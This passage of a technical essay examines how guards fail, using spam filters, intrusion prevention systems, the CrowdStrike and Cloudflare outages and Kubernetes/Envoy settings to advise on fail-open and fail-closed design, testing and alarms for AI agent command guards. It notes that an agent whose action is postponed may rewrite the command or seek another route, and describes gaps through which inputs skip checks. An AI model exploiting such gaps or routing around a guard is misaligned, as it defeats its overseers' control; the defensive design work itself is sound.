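These precautions are sensible, but they don't protect the classifier from a bad rule. On a server with network tests on, the date rule added 3.384 points to the score used for learning. A good message then needed −3.3 points from other rules to fall below 0.1, so the filter must have almost stopped learning from good mail. The date rule also supplied all 3 header points required to learn a message as spam, and the message needed only 8.6 more points to reach 12.0. The classifier's training therefore shifted towards spam while the classifier was the main protection against the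 date rule. A few hours of this probably did little harm, but some servers must have run the old rule for much longer.

Missing checks can also mislead the classifier. SpamAssassin learns a message as good if it scores below 0.1, and a message that matches no rules scores 0. If blocklist queries fail for a day, spam that would have matched only the blocklists gets through, and SpamAssassin learns it as good. After the blocklists return, the classifier keeps taking points off similar spam until someone tells SpamAssassin to forget those messages or learn them as spam.

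Apache's wiki suggests thresholds of −0.001 and 9.0 instead. The −0.001 threshold is safer because a message then needs some sign that it is good. The 9.0 threshold gives the classifier more examples of spam, but more of them will be mislabeled.

Another option is to train the classifier only on messages where it disagrees with the label. According to the manual, this saves space and usually works well. But if a broken rule mislabels messages, the classifier disagrees with the label on the ones it judged correctly, and the filter then trains it to get them wrong.

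### What carries over to guards on AI systems

Separate score sets are well worth copying. A team whose guard adds up scores can fit a second set of weights without the classifier and use it whenever the classifier returns nothing. The guard should choose the set for each input according to which components returned a result. SpamAssassin's choice depends mainly on which components were available beforehand, which is why the "Dear friend" message could get through.

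The history of ORDB is also relevant to any guard that relies on another company's model. Providers retire models, and a guard that fails open on errors could run for months without its classifier. Each outside component needs someone at the company using it who would notice if it shut down. SpamAssassin's wide gap between the two thresholds and its exclusion of the classifier's own points are a good minimum for AI guards that learn automatically. Mail filters' mistakes are easier to correct, though, because recipients can find good mail in the spam folder and spam in the inbox, whereas an action that a guard blocks never runs.

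Spamc passes mail on after an error, which is a poor precedent for agents. An extra junk message wastes a few seconds, so H is tiny, while losing a message could be serious. For an agent with access to a production database, H may be enormous. Adding up points is also riskier for such an agent. Spam tends to have many weak signs, so it makes sense to weigh them together. But a command that deletes the only backup is harmful because of that one fact, and no number of harmless features should offset it. Such cases need a deny rule that overrides the score.

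Temporary rejection is hard to transfer from mail servers to agents. A guard can return "not now" as a separate answer from "no", much as Claude Code does. A mail server that receives "not now" sends the same message again later, but an agent may rewrite the command or look for another way to get the result, so the guard has to check a new action instead of the one it postponed. For agents to get the same benefit, the software around them has to hold the original action and resubmit it unchanged, rather than leave the retry to the model.

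## What intrusion prevention systems do when inspection fails

A network device has only a moment to pass or block each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, whereas a mail server can defer a message for the sender to retry later. The makers of intrusion detection systems have therefore had to plan for failed inspection in unusual detail. Suricata and Snort, two widely used open-source systems, are good examples because their settings are public. Both compare traffic mainly with signatures, fixed rules that describe known attacks.

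### Passive and inline placement

A passive detector receives a copy of the traffic and raises alerts. The original packets never wait for it, so it always fails open. An inline system, usually called an intrusion prevention system, holds each packet until inspection is complete. This allows it to stop an attack, but its failure can also interrupt the network, so someone has to decide whether traffic should pass uninspected or be blocked when the system fails.

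Cisco, which maintains Snort, also sells firewalls that run it. Cisco's *Snort restart traffic behavior* sets out what happens while Snort is down:

| Placement | Traffic while Snort is down |
|---|---|
| Passive | Continues without inspection |
| Inline, tap mode | Continues without inspection |
| Inline, fail open enabled | Continues without inspection, sometimes after a delay of several seconds |
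| Inline, fail open disabled | Stops |
| Routed, connections preserved (default) | Most existing connections continue without inspection, and new ones stop |
| Routed, connections not preserved | Stops |

In tap mode, the device sits inline but forwards each packet immediately and inspects a copy, so traffic keeps flowing if inspection fails, as it would with a passive detector. The default for routed traffic is a compromise that lets existing connections continue but makes new ones wait until inspection resumes. An attacker who connected before the failure can therefore continue too.

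### Busy, stopped, starting up or without power

Inspection can fail because Snort has stopped or because it can't keep up. Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set* describes separate fail-open settings for the two cases, "Down" and "Busy". An older option, Failsafe, was a single switch. Cisco's *Inline Sets* explains that with Failsafe enabled, traffic passed in both cases. Disabling it made the system fail closed only when Snort was busy, and traffic still passed when Snort was down.

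The combination makes some sense because anyone who can send enough traffic can make Snort busy, whereas many restarts follow a configuration change by the administrator. In the decision rule, q is therefore probably higher when Snort is busy. But the firewall can't always identify the cause. According to Cisco, the process that hands packets to Snort doesn't detect whether Snort is slow or stuck.

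Power cuts are handled by a different mechanism, hardware bypass, which lets traffic through a device that has lost power. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* warns that a software failure that triggers fail-open does not trigger hardware bypass. A device with hardware bypass on and fail-open off therefore blocks all traffic when Snort crashes, even though it passes all traffic during a power cut.

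Gentoo Linux's *inline-init-failopen* documents a Snort build option that affects startup. Without it, no traffic passes until Snort is ready. Defaults also differ between vendors that use Snort. Forcepoint's *Add Access rules for Snort inspection* notes that the company's firewall allows traffic by default if Snort inspection fails.

On Linux, Suricata can receive packets from a queue in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Suricata's *Setting up IPS/inline for Linux* explains that if no program is reading the queue, the kernel drops the packets unless the administrator has added the option `bypass`. Letting packets through when the queue is full requires a separate setting, which Kumar (2012) contributed to the kernel in *netfilter*. *Implement/test "fail-open" option*, from OISF, the foundation that develops Suricata, recommends this setting for administrators who want to "privilege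 network behavior over security". With only `bypass` set, the kernel lets packets through when no program is reading the queue but drops them when the queue is full, the same combination as Cisco's disabled Failsafe.

### Suricata's policy for each kind of failure

Suricata can also be unable to inspect some traffic while running normally. Suricata's *Exception Policies* lists six such failures, each with its own setting. The table shows the defaults for an inline system.

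| Failure | Default |
|---|---|
| Memory for tracking connections runs out | Drop the connection |
| Memory for putting a connection's data in order runs out | Drop the connection |
| No room for a record of a new connection | Drop the packet |
| No room to reassemble a packet that arrived in fragments | Drop the packet |
| Suricata missed the start of a connection | Drop the connection, unless the administrator accepts such connections |
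| A parser can't make sense of a protocol such as HTTP | Drop the connection |

A master switch sets all six at once, and any individual setting overrides it. Administrators have good reason to override it because the failures have different causes. A flood of traffic can exhaust the memory, so failing closed makes sense when memory runs out. Suricata most often misses the start of a connection because it has just restarted. Under the default, a restart cuts off every open connection, including long database sessions and file transfers. Most programs reconnect, and Suricata can inspect the new connection from the start, but a company whose programs don't reconnect may prefer to let the existing connections finish.

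One policy can also trigger another. If Suricata drops a packet for lack of memory, it may treat the rest of that connection as one whose start it missed, and apply the policy for such connections as well. An administrator who chose to drop only individual packets could end up dropping whole connections.

There are also two ways to fail open. `pass-flow` turns off detection for the connection but keeps parsing and logging it, so analysts can review it afterwards. `bypass` stops all processing. `pass-flow` is a better model for AI guards because a guard that allows an unchecked action can still record it in full.

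An older edition of Suricata's *Exception Policies* says that before version 7.0, Suricata ignored all these failures by default, which generally let the traffic through. Upgrading without changing the configuration therefore switched Suricata from failing open to failing closed. Setting the master switch to `ignore` restores the old behaviour, but if every policy is off, Suricata also stops counting the failures.

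### Why pass rules come first

Suricata's rules have four actions: pass, drop, reject (which drops the packet and notifies both sides) and alert. By default, Suricata applies them in that order, according to its configuration guide. When a pass rule matches, Suricata stops checking the packet and, if the packet belongs to a TCP connection, lets the whole connection through. This order, known as permit overrides, is the opposite of Claude Code's.

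This is presumably because most signatures come from outside suppliers, and a company needs a way to make exceptions without editing them. But a pass rule written to override one bad signature also exempts the traffic it matches from every other signature, including any the supplier adds later.

AWS's network firewall uses Suricata's rule language. AWS explains that the default action order runs every pass rule before any drop rule, whatever their priority numbers. AWS's *ruleOrder* recommends strict order instead, which runs rules in the sequence the administrator wrote them.

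Suricata's *Firewall Mode Design* describes an experimental mode that separates accepting traffic from exempting it from inspection. Firewall rules run first and drop whatever they don't explicitly accept. The ordinary signatures then check the accepted traffic and can still drop it, unless the firewall rule also includes a separate `pass`. Designers of AI guards could copy this by making "allow this action" and "skip the classifier" separate instructions, so that nobody bypasses the classifier by accident.

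### Why learned detectors were left to raise alerts

Signatures find only attacks that somebody has already described. Anomaly detection tries to find the rest by learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging whatever differs. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why, after many years of research, operators hardly used anomaly detection and relied almost entirely on signatures.

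Their main answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in a shop's book recommendations. A wrong recommendation loses the shop very little, but an error in intrusion detection results in "vulnerability or in wasted analyst time", according to *Considerations and Pitfalls*, a set of slides that credits the general point to Sommer. Traffic varies so much, even on one network, that unusual activity is often harmless, and an alert that reports only a deviation leaves the analyst to work out what the deviation means. Good test data was also scarce, so a high score in a paper was weak evidence that a detector would work on a live network.

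Given these problems, it made sense to let a learned detector raise alerts and leave the blocking to signatures, because a false block can cut off a customer, while a false alert wastes only a few minutes. Almost all traffic is harmless, so by Axelsson's base-rate argument, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

The division has since weakened, at least on individual computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes trained models that run on customers' machines and both detect and prevent attacks. This fits Sommer and Paxson's reasoning, since a model trained on many malicious programs can look for similar ones. Most classifiers in AI guards also learn from examples of harm, so the objection to anomaly detection applies to them less than the points about damaging errors and poor test data.

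Researchers are still working on the problem of network traffic models that do well only on familiar data. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares language models with older methods when the traffic changes and when attackers try to evade detection. It cites a recent study of "generalization failure" in detectors for industrial networks. A team should therefore assume that a detector trained on other networks' traffic will make more mistakes on the team's own traffic until the team has measured them.

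### What analysts say about false alarms

Large organisations have security operations centres, where analysts decide which alarms are real. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Eighteen thought that automated systems can't do the initial analysis alone. Only two used tools based on machine learning, though that share has probably risen since.

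The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent gave the same proportion, one real threat in every 100 alerts, but another reported 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 21 interviewees worked at British centres, and the researchers recruited participants through existing contacts, so the numbers don't represent the whole industry well. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem.

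The interviews may explain the disagreement. Analysts distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant happened, from what one called "benign triggers", in which the signature matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, a signature for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run old software. Most of the 99% were benign triggers. A guard that blocked on the Java signature would stop legitimate work, so for a guard both kinds are false positives. False alarms call for a better detector, while benign triggers call for an exception or more information about the company.

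One customer sold a folding table called a "drop table", and every order set off a signature for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Learned models of normal behaviour can make a similar mistake. One customer had no traffic on Fridays, probably because its working week was different, and this misled an analyst's team.

Several analysts also complained that they can't inspect the fixed rules in commercial products because the signatures are secret. They see an alarm with a one-sentence description but can't find out what triggered it.

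*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million alerts collected over four years from one centre, or about 79,000 a day. The centre protects an American supercomputing facility, for which Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of real attacks over 20 years. If those reports came at a steady rate, there were about 2.5 million alerts for each one. This doesn't mean that most of the alerts were false, because failed attacks also raise alerts and one attack can raise many.

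Analysts judge alarms fairly well when they look closely. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alarms from their own security operations centre. The employees judged 83% of them correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A team that trains a classifier on such judgements should probably not treat the analysts' stated reasons as reliable labels.

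An alert-only system stops an attack only if someone acts on the alert. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore alerted the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider turning it off normal, because most security operations centres don't trust their tools enough to risk an automatic decision that disrupts business.

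### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's product combines trained models with a rule engine. The models come with new versions of the software, but the company sends rules separately so it can respond quickly to new attacks. The faulty update contained only rules, which CrowdStrike describes as "separate and distinct" from its AI.

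The fault dated from February, when a new version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules all used a wildcard for the 21st input, so the engine never had to read that input.

One of the two rules released on 19 July needed a real value for the 21st input. The program that validates new rules approved it because that program also expected 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the rule engine then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. The engine ran inside the Windows kernel, where such an error crashes the whole computer. Because the software loads early when Windows starts, many machines crashed again on every restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the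 usual number of machines were online.

CrowdStrike found six faults and made a change for each:

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of inputs defined with the number supplied | The build tool compares them |
| The rule engine did not check the length of the list before reading it | It checks every time |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st place | Tests use a real value in every place |
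| The validator assumed 21 inputs | It rejects rules that need more inputs than the software supplies |
| Only the first rule of each type ran in a full test | Every new rule does |
| New rules did not go out in stages | They go to small groups first, and customers can choose where and when to install them |

The first five changes make this kind of crash unlikely, and the last limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had stopped after updating 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

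The CrowdStrike outage closely resembles Cloudflare's in November 2025. In both cases, the code that read a file expected a different number of items. The company had sent the file everywhere at once because it treated the file as data, which it released less cautiously than code. Cloudflare's file belonged to a classifier and CrowdStrike's to a rule engine, so fixed rules, though predictable, are also vulnerable to this fault.

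### Keep enforcement running when detection crashes

When Suricata reads packets from the Linux queue, the kernel holds the packets and Suricata runs as an ordinary program. If Suricata crashes, the kernel keeps running and applies the failure policy the administrator set. CrowdStrike's rule engine ran in the kernel itself, so when it crashed, nothing was left running to apply a failure policy. CrowdStrike put it there because its software has to start before any malware does, and because, the company argues, Windows doesn't yet let a strong security product work entirely outside the kernel.

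AI guards rarely face that constraint. The code that finally allows or blocks an action can be a small program that waits for a verdict, enforces a deadline and looks up the failure policy. The classifier, the rule files and their parsers can run in a separate process, because they change often and handle untrusted input. If that process crashes, the result is a `NoVerdict` and the guard keeps running.

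### Measure a check before it blocks

A team can easily test an intrusion prevention rule before relying on it, because switching the rule's action from "alert" to "drop" is a small edit. During the trial, the team counts the harmless traffic that the rule would have blocked. Suppose a new signature fires 300 times in two weeks and analysts find three attacks among the matches. Blocking is then worthwhile if H is more than 99 times B. That may well be true if the other 297 connections were trivial, so a signature that raises too many false alarms for analysts can still be useful for blocking.

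The trial has to cover the kinds of traffic the rule will be applied to later. SpamAssassin's faulty date rule would have passed a trial in December 2009 with almost no false positives. For a company's agents, the trial should probably include at least one month-end and one major release, when the agents do things they rarely do otherwise.

A trial can also drop traffic it was meant to leave alone, so its settings are worth checking. In a thread on the OISF issue tracker, a developer described testing Suricata's firewall mode with its defaults changed from "drop" to "accept and alert". At the time, administrators had to change the default separately for every stage of every protocol, and Suricata kept dropping unmatched traffic at any stage they missed. Suricata's documentation now includes defaults that cover a whole protocol or all traffic.

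A trial in alert mode would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the machines crashed while evaluating the rule, before its verdict mattered. A new check therefore needs both a trial in alert mode, which limits the harm from wrong verdicts, and a staged release, which also limits the harm from crashes.

### Set failure behaviour by type of traffic

On Linux, an administrator can set the `bypass` option separately for each rule that sends packets to a queue. A company could use it to let internet phone calls through if Suricata stops, because a dropped call is an immediate nuisance, while blocking connections to its payment database until inspection resumes.

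An AI guard can sort actions in the same way, as long as the sorting doesn't depend on the component that failed. Suricata's queue rules use simple facts such as the port number, which the kernel can read when Suricata is down. For an agent, the equivalent facts are the tool name, the folder and the destination server. If only the classifier can tell whether a command touches production, the guard has to treat every command as though it might when the classifier fails.

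## Test the failure paths and monitor them in service

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers switched off a tool for testing new rules, which triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's web application firewall holds part of each request to customers' sites in memory while it checks for attacks. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), engineers were gradually raising the size of this buffer from 128 KB to 1 MB across their servers to catch attacks on a newly found flaw in React. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

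The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules, in this case the ones under test. The engineers followed the written procedure and disabled the rule with a killswitch they had used in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule. The firewall correctly skipped the rule. The code that gathered the results afterwards still tried to read the rule's results, and it crashed because there were none.

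The older of Cloudflare's two proxies then answered nearly every request to the affected sites with an error. Those sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The team declared an incident three minutes after the change and had restored all traffic after 25 minutes. The newer proxy, the one that crashed in November, did not have this bug.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that the engineers turned off the testing tool because it had reached a limit of its own. Trying the killswitch once on each type of rule would probably have exposed the bug much earlier.

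### Force each failure and check the final decision

In both outages, Cloudflare's code handled the unusual condition correctly at first, but a later step crashed. A test of only the first step would have passed both times, so each test should run an input through to the final decision.

A team can turn its list of outcomes into tests by replacing the classifier with a stand-in server that gives scripted replies. The stand-in can wait past the deadline, drop the connection, or send truncated JSON. A similar stand-in can simulate rule engine failures. To test configuration failures, the team gives the guard a damaged file, first with a recent working copy available and then with an expired one.

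The table gives the expected results for two guards, a fail-open bot filter on a public website and a fail-closed check on an agent's shell commands. No rule matches unless the row mentions one.

| Forced condition | Bot filter (fails open) | Command guard (fails closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the deadline | Allow | Block |
| Classifier drops the connection | Allow | Block |
| Classifier's reply is unreadable | Allow | Block |
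| Input exceeds the size limit | Block | Block |
| New configuration is damaged, old copy is recent | Use the old copy's verdict | Use the old copy's verdict |
| New configuration is damaged, old copy has expired | Allow | Block |
| Rule engine fails, classifier allows | Allow | Block |
| Rule engine fails, classifier blocks | Block | Block |
| Deny rule matches, classifier is down | Block | Block |
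| Narrow allow rule matches, classifier is down | Allow | Allow |

Both guards block the oversized input, even the one that otherwise fails open. Real systems also often handle size separately from other failures. Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, can have an outside service decide whether to let each request in. *ext auth server*, a reference page from the gateway company Solo.io, explains that Envoy rejects a request whose body exceeds the buffer limit without calling that service, even if the administrator has chosen to fail open. The default limit is only 4 KB. Another option makes Envoy send the service the first part of the body instead of rejecting the request, so the verdict covers only that part.

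The test input should also be one that the failure policy and the working classifier would handle differently. To check that the command guard fails closed, a tester can time out the classifier and send a harmless command, which only the failure policy would block. Blocking a dangerous command would be weak evidence, because the timeout may not have taken effect and the classifier may have blocked the command as usual. For a guard that fails open, the tester needs an input that the working classifier would block, and a test environment where that input can do no damage.

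Using the types from the earlier Python sketches, two short tests cover every cause of failure in the command guard's policy table:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("cause", Cause)
def test_no_verdict_blocks(cause):
    result = decide(RuleResult.NO_MATCH, lambda: NoVerdict(cause))
    assert not let_through(result, POLICY)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("cause", Cause)
def test_deny_rule_still_blocks(cause):
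    result = decide(RuleResult.DENY, lambda: NoVerdict(cause))
    assert not let_through(result, POLICY)
```

The first test also catches a missing policy entry before the code goes into service. But both tests start with an already constructed `NoVerdict`, so they skip the code that turns a real timeout into one. Only the stand-in server tests that code.

Each test with the stand-in should end by restoring normal replies and checking that the next verdict comes from the classifier. Otherwise, a guard could pass every test and still remain in fallback mode after the first real outage ends.

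### Put the failure choice where people can review it

Tests are easier to write when the failure policy is a named setting and not a consequence of how somebody wrote an error handler. Kubernetes and Envoy both have such a setting. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* and Envoy's *External Authorization* document these options:

| | Kubernetes admission webhook | Envoy external authorisation |
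|---|---|---|
| Fail closed (default) | `failurePolicy: Fail` | `failure_mode_allow: false` |
| Fail open | `failurePolicy: Ignore` | `failure_mode_allow: true` |
| Default time limit | 10 seconds | 200 milliseconds |
| Counter for requests allowed unchecked | `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count` | `failure_mode_allowed` |

A reviewer can see a change to one of these lines before it takes effect, and a script can list every check in the company that fails open. The setting can also differ by type of request. In an example from Kubernetes, two entries call the same checking service. The entry for most requests fails open, while the one for requests that change access permissions fails closed. The second entry also exempts specially authorised users so they can make repairs when the service is down.

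Teams should write the fail-open setting explicitly in the configuration file so that it can be reviewed, because defaults change. API7's AISIX, a gateway between applications and AI models, switched its default from failing open to failing closed in version 0.11.0. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* also warns that `fail_open` used to have no effect on keyword and personal-data checks. If an administrator set it to `true` on one of these checks back then, the check will start letting through content that the gateway can't read after an upgrade. Teams should therefore also rerun the failure tests after every upgrade.

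The people and programs on either side of a guard often can't tell whether it made a decision or failed. *Envoy ext_authz failure_mode_allowed*, a guide from the monitoring company Netdata, notes that when Envoy fails closed, clients by default get the same 403 error they usually get for a real denial. When Envoy fails open, it can add a header that marks the request as unchecked. The service behind it could then allow reads but not writes until the checks resume. The header has been off by default since Envoy 1.28.

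### Find the inputs that never reach the guard

A failure setting has no effect on input that the guard never receives. AISIX runs no checks on its file upload and download routes, and API7 states that this holds whatever the value of `fail_open`. The usage records don't show the gap, so an administrator could attach a strict check to the whole system, see no failures, and wrongly conclude that it covers files.

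Whether a check runs can also depend on how a request is addressed or labeled. In AISIX, a check attached to one model doesn't run on requests addressed to a group of models, even when the gateway passes the request to that model. In Kubernetes, a webhook can select requests by their labels, but users may be able to set those labels, so Kubernetes recommends selecting by label only for checks that users opt in to.

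Other gaps last only while a system restarts. Kubernetes normally stores its policies inside the cluster, so a cluster that is starting up or recovering from a backup can serve requests before its policies exist. Kubernetes (2026) describes an experimental feature in version 1.36 that loads policies from files before the server accepts any requests. If a file is invalid at startup, the server does not start. If a later update is invalid, the server logs the error and keeps the previous version. Each server reads its own files, so Kubernetes publishes a fingerprint of each server's configuration for administrators to compare.

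Envoy's `disabled` counter tracks one kind of gap, requests that Envoy let through because an administrator had switched off the check. Without such a counter, the team can compare totals from independent sources. Suppose the rule engine in the running example allows 400,000 actions a day and passes 100,000 to the classifier. If the agents' own logs show 510,000 actions, about 10,000 bypassed the guard. To find out where, the team can test every route on its full list with an input that the guard should block.

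### What to record and when to raise an alarm

An alarm has to distinguish the running example's usual 500 failed calls a day from an outage or an attack. These levels assume steady traffic and independent failures:

| Measure | Normal level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with no verdict | 500 a day | 35 in five minutes, or 570 in a day |
| Actions allowed unchecked | 500 a day or none, depending on the policy | Any that the policy should have blocked |
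| Actions blocked without a verdict | 500 a day or none, depending on the policy | Any that the policy should have allowed |
| Classifier blocks | 20 an hour | None in an hour, or 40 |
| Allow rules that the classifier disagrees with | 16 a day in a sample of 4,000 actions | 32 in a day |
| Time added to each action | Measured in a trial | Twice the normal 99th percentile |

The five-minute alarm is for outages, and goes off after about 30 seconds if every call fails. The daily alarm is for slower problems. If attackers made the classifier fail on all 100 harmful actions, spread over a day, they would add only one failure every 14 minutes, too few to set off any short-term alarm. But the daily total would rise to about 600, and chance alone would push it to 570 only once every two or three years. Real failures vary more from day to day than chance alone would predict, so a team may need to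 set the alarm level higher. Counting failures by cause and by agent helps, because 100 extra failures from one agent are easy to see even when the total looks normal.

Netdata's guide treats any request that Envoy lets through unchecked as a security incident. In the running example, that would mean 20 alarms an hour, and people would soon ignore them. The rule becomes practical if the guard first retries each failed call. That leaves two or three failures a day, so the team can set the alarm at 10. The guard should still record failed first attempts, because successful retries would otherwise hide a classifier that was getting steadily worse.

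An alarm that fires when the guard blocks too few actions catches a classifier that has started to allow everything without reporting an error. If the guard normally blocks 20 actions an hour, an hour with no blocks would almost never happen by chance, though a company whose agents are idle at night needs a longer window. The team can also send two test actions through the guard every few minutes, one that it should allow and one that it should block. The harmful test action must be unable to run even if the guard allows it, as in Anthropic's study of human approval.

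An allow rule skips the classifier, so disagreements between the two normally go unseen. To measure them, the guard can run the classifier on 1% of the actions that rules allow, without acting on the result. A person can easily review the resulting disagreements, about 16 a day. Running the classifier on a sample of denied actions too would expose a deny rule that suddenly matches everything, as SpamAssassin's date rule did.

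Counters can be misleading. Kubernetes counts rejections with a label that separates failed calls from real denials, and a team that ignores the label will mistake an outage for a wave of attacks. Kubernetes also classes its fail-open counter as alpha, so a later version may rename or remove it and leave an alarm without data. In AISIX, one request can count as both unchecked and blocked, since one check may fail open before another blocks the request. If an administrator lets oversized streamed replies through, AISIX doesn't record them as unchecked.

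### Set time limits from complete measurements

Default time limits can be too short or too long for a learned classifier. Envoy's default of 200 milliseconds is reasonable for looking up a user's permissions. But in OpenAI's tests, a guard based on gpt-4.1-mini took 1.5 seconds for a typical call, so nearly every call would time out without a verdict under Envoy's default. Kubernetes' default of 10 seconds would be long enough, but if the classifier hung during an outage, an agent with 200 checked actions could spend 33 minutes waiting. Kubernetes recommends a short time limit and expects most webhooks to answer within milliseconds.

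A team that sets the classifier's timeout from its own logs can set it too low, because the logs may leave out the slowest calls. Envoy, for example, doesn't fill in its duration field for a request that never completes. If the timeout is two seconds and 5% of calls exceed it, the 99th percentile of the logged durations will still be under two seconds. If the team then lowers the timeout to match, more calls time out and the next set of logs looks even faster. The team has to measure with a much longer timeout to see the true distribution, ideally while the classifier's answers don't affect anything.

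### Run a new component without enforcement first

A trial without enforcement gives the team those measurements along with the classifier's verdicts on real traffic. How long it should last depends on the failure rate the team wants to rule out. If a component fails with probability p on each call, the chance of no failures in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate when none of the n calls fails.

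| Goal | Trials needed without a failure | Time in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| No-verdict rate below 0.5% | 600 calls | 9 minutes |
| False positive rate below 0.1% | 3,000 harmless actions | 43 minutes |
| False negative rate below 5% | 60 harmful actions | 14 hours |

The times are minimums because nine minutes of traffic may come from only a few projects, and similar calls are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. The last row also doesn't include the labeling work. At a base rate of 0.1%, people would have to label about 60,000 actions to find 60 harmful ones. Measuring misses with a prepared set of harmful examples takes much less work, though it is less realistic.

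A few failures don't invalidate a trial. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. Anthropic's classifier has a false positive rate of 0.4% and would flag about 12 of 3,000 harmless actions, so requiring zero false positives would rule out a usable component. To find out whether a new classifier is better than the old one, the team can run both on the same traffic and label only the actions on which they disagree.

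AISIX's monitor mode, used for trials, records what a check would have blocked and lets the content through. But the gateway still refuses a request it can't read, unless every check that reads the request is set to fail open. Monitor mode also records a "would block" result when a checking service is unreachable, so the team has to separate these records by cause before it counts false positives. Enforcement holds back streamed replies but monitor mode doesn't, so users may first notice the delay when the team turns enforcement on.

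Failing open also does not put a guard in trial mode. When administrators install a webhook that modifies requests, Kubernetes advises them to set it to fail open (`Ignore`) and try it in one test area of the cluster before expanding its use. This setting protects the cluster if the webhook crashes, but a working webhook still changes every request it receives. Kubernetes recommends keeping `Ignore` permanently for these webhooks and adding a separate check that validates the final result, so that requests the webhook failed to correct must still pass validation.

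### Release changes in stages and rehearse the recovery

At the time of both outages, Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers. By May 2026, according to Cloudflare, most configuration changes followed the same process. Each team defines in advance which measurements indicate a failed release, how fast a release proceeds, and what happens if it fails. Cloudflare has also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. For example, the service that runs customers' own programs is updated for free accounts first, and went through more than 50 rounds of releases in one week.

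If an update silently disables the classifier in a guard that fails open, the website behind the guard stays up, returns no errors, and may even get faster. A release system that monitors only errors and speed would roll the update out to everyone. The release system also has to monitor the share of calls that return no verdict and the number of blocks.

The first stage needs enough traffic to reveal a rise in the failure rate. With 1% of the running example's traffic, the team would see about five failures a day at the normal rate and 10 if the rate doubled, which are hard to tell apart. With 10%, the counts would be about 50 and 100, which are easier to distinguish. A classifier that fails on every call would be obvious within minutes at either size.

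Cloudflare also found that its own security systems had slowed its engineers during both outages by keeping them from the tools they needed. In November, customers without an active session couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them. A team with a smaller guard can hold a similar drill by cutting off the classifier for ten minutes in a test environment. The team will find out whether the alarm reaches anybody, and whether that person can repair the guard while it is blocking commands.
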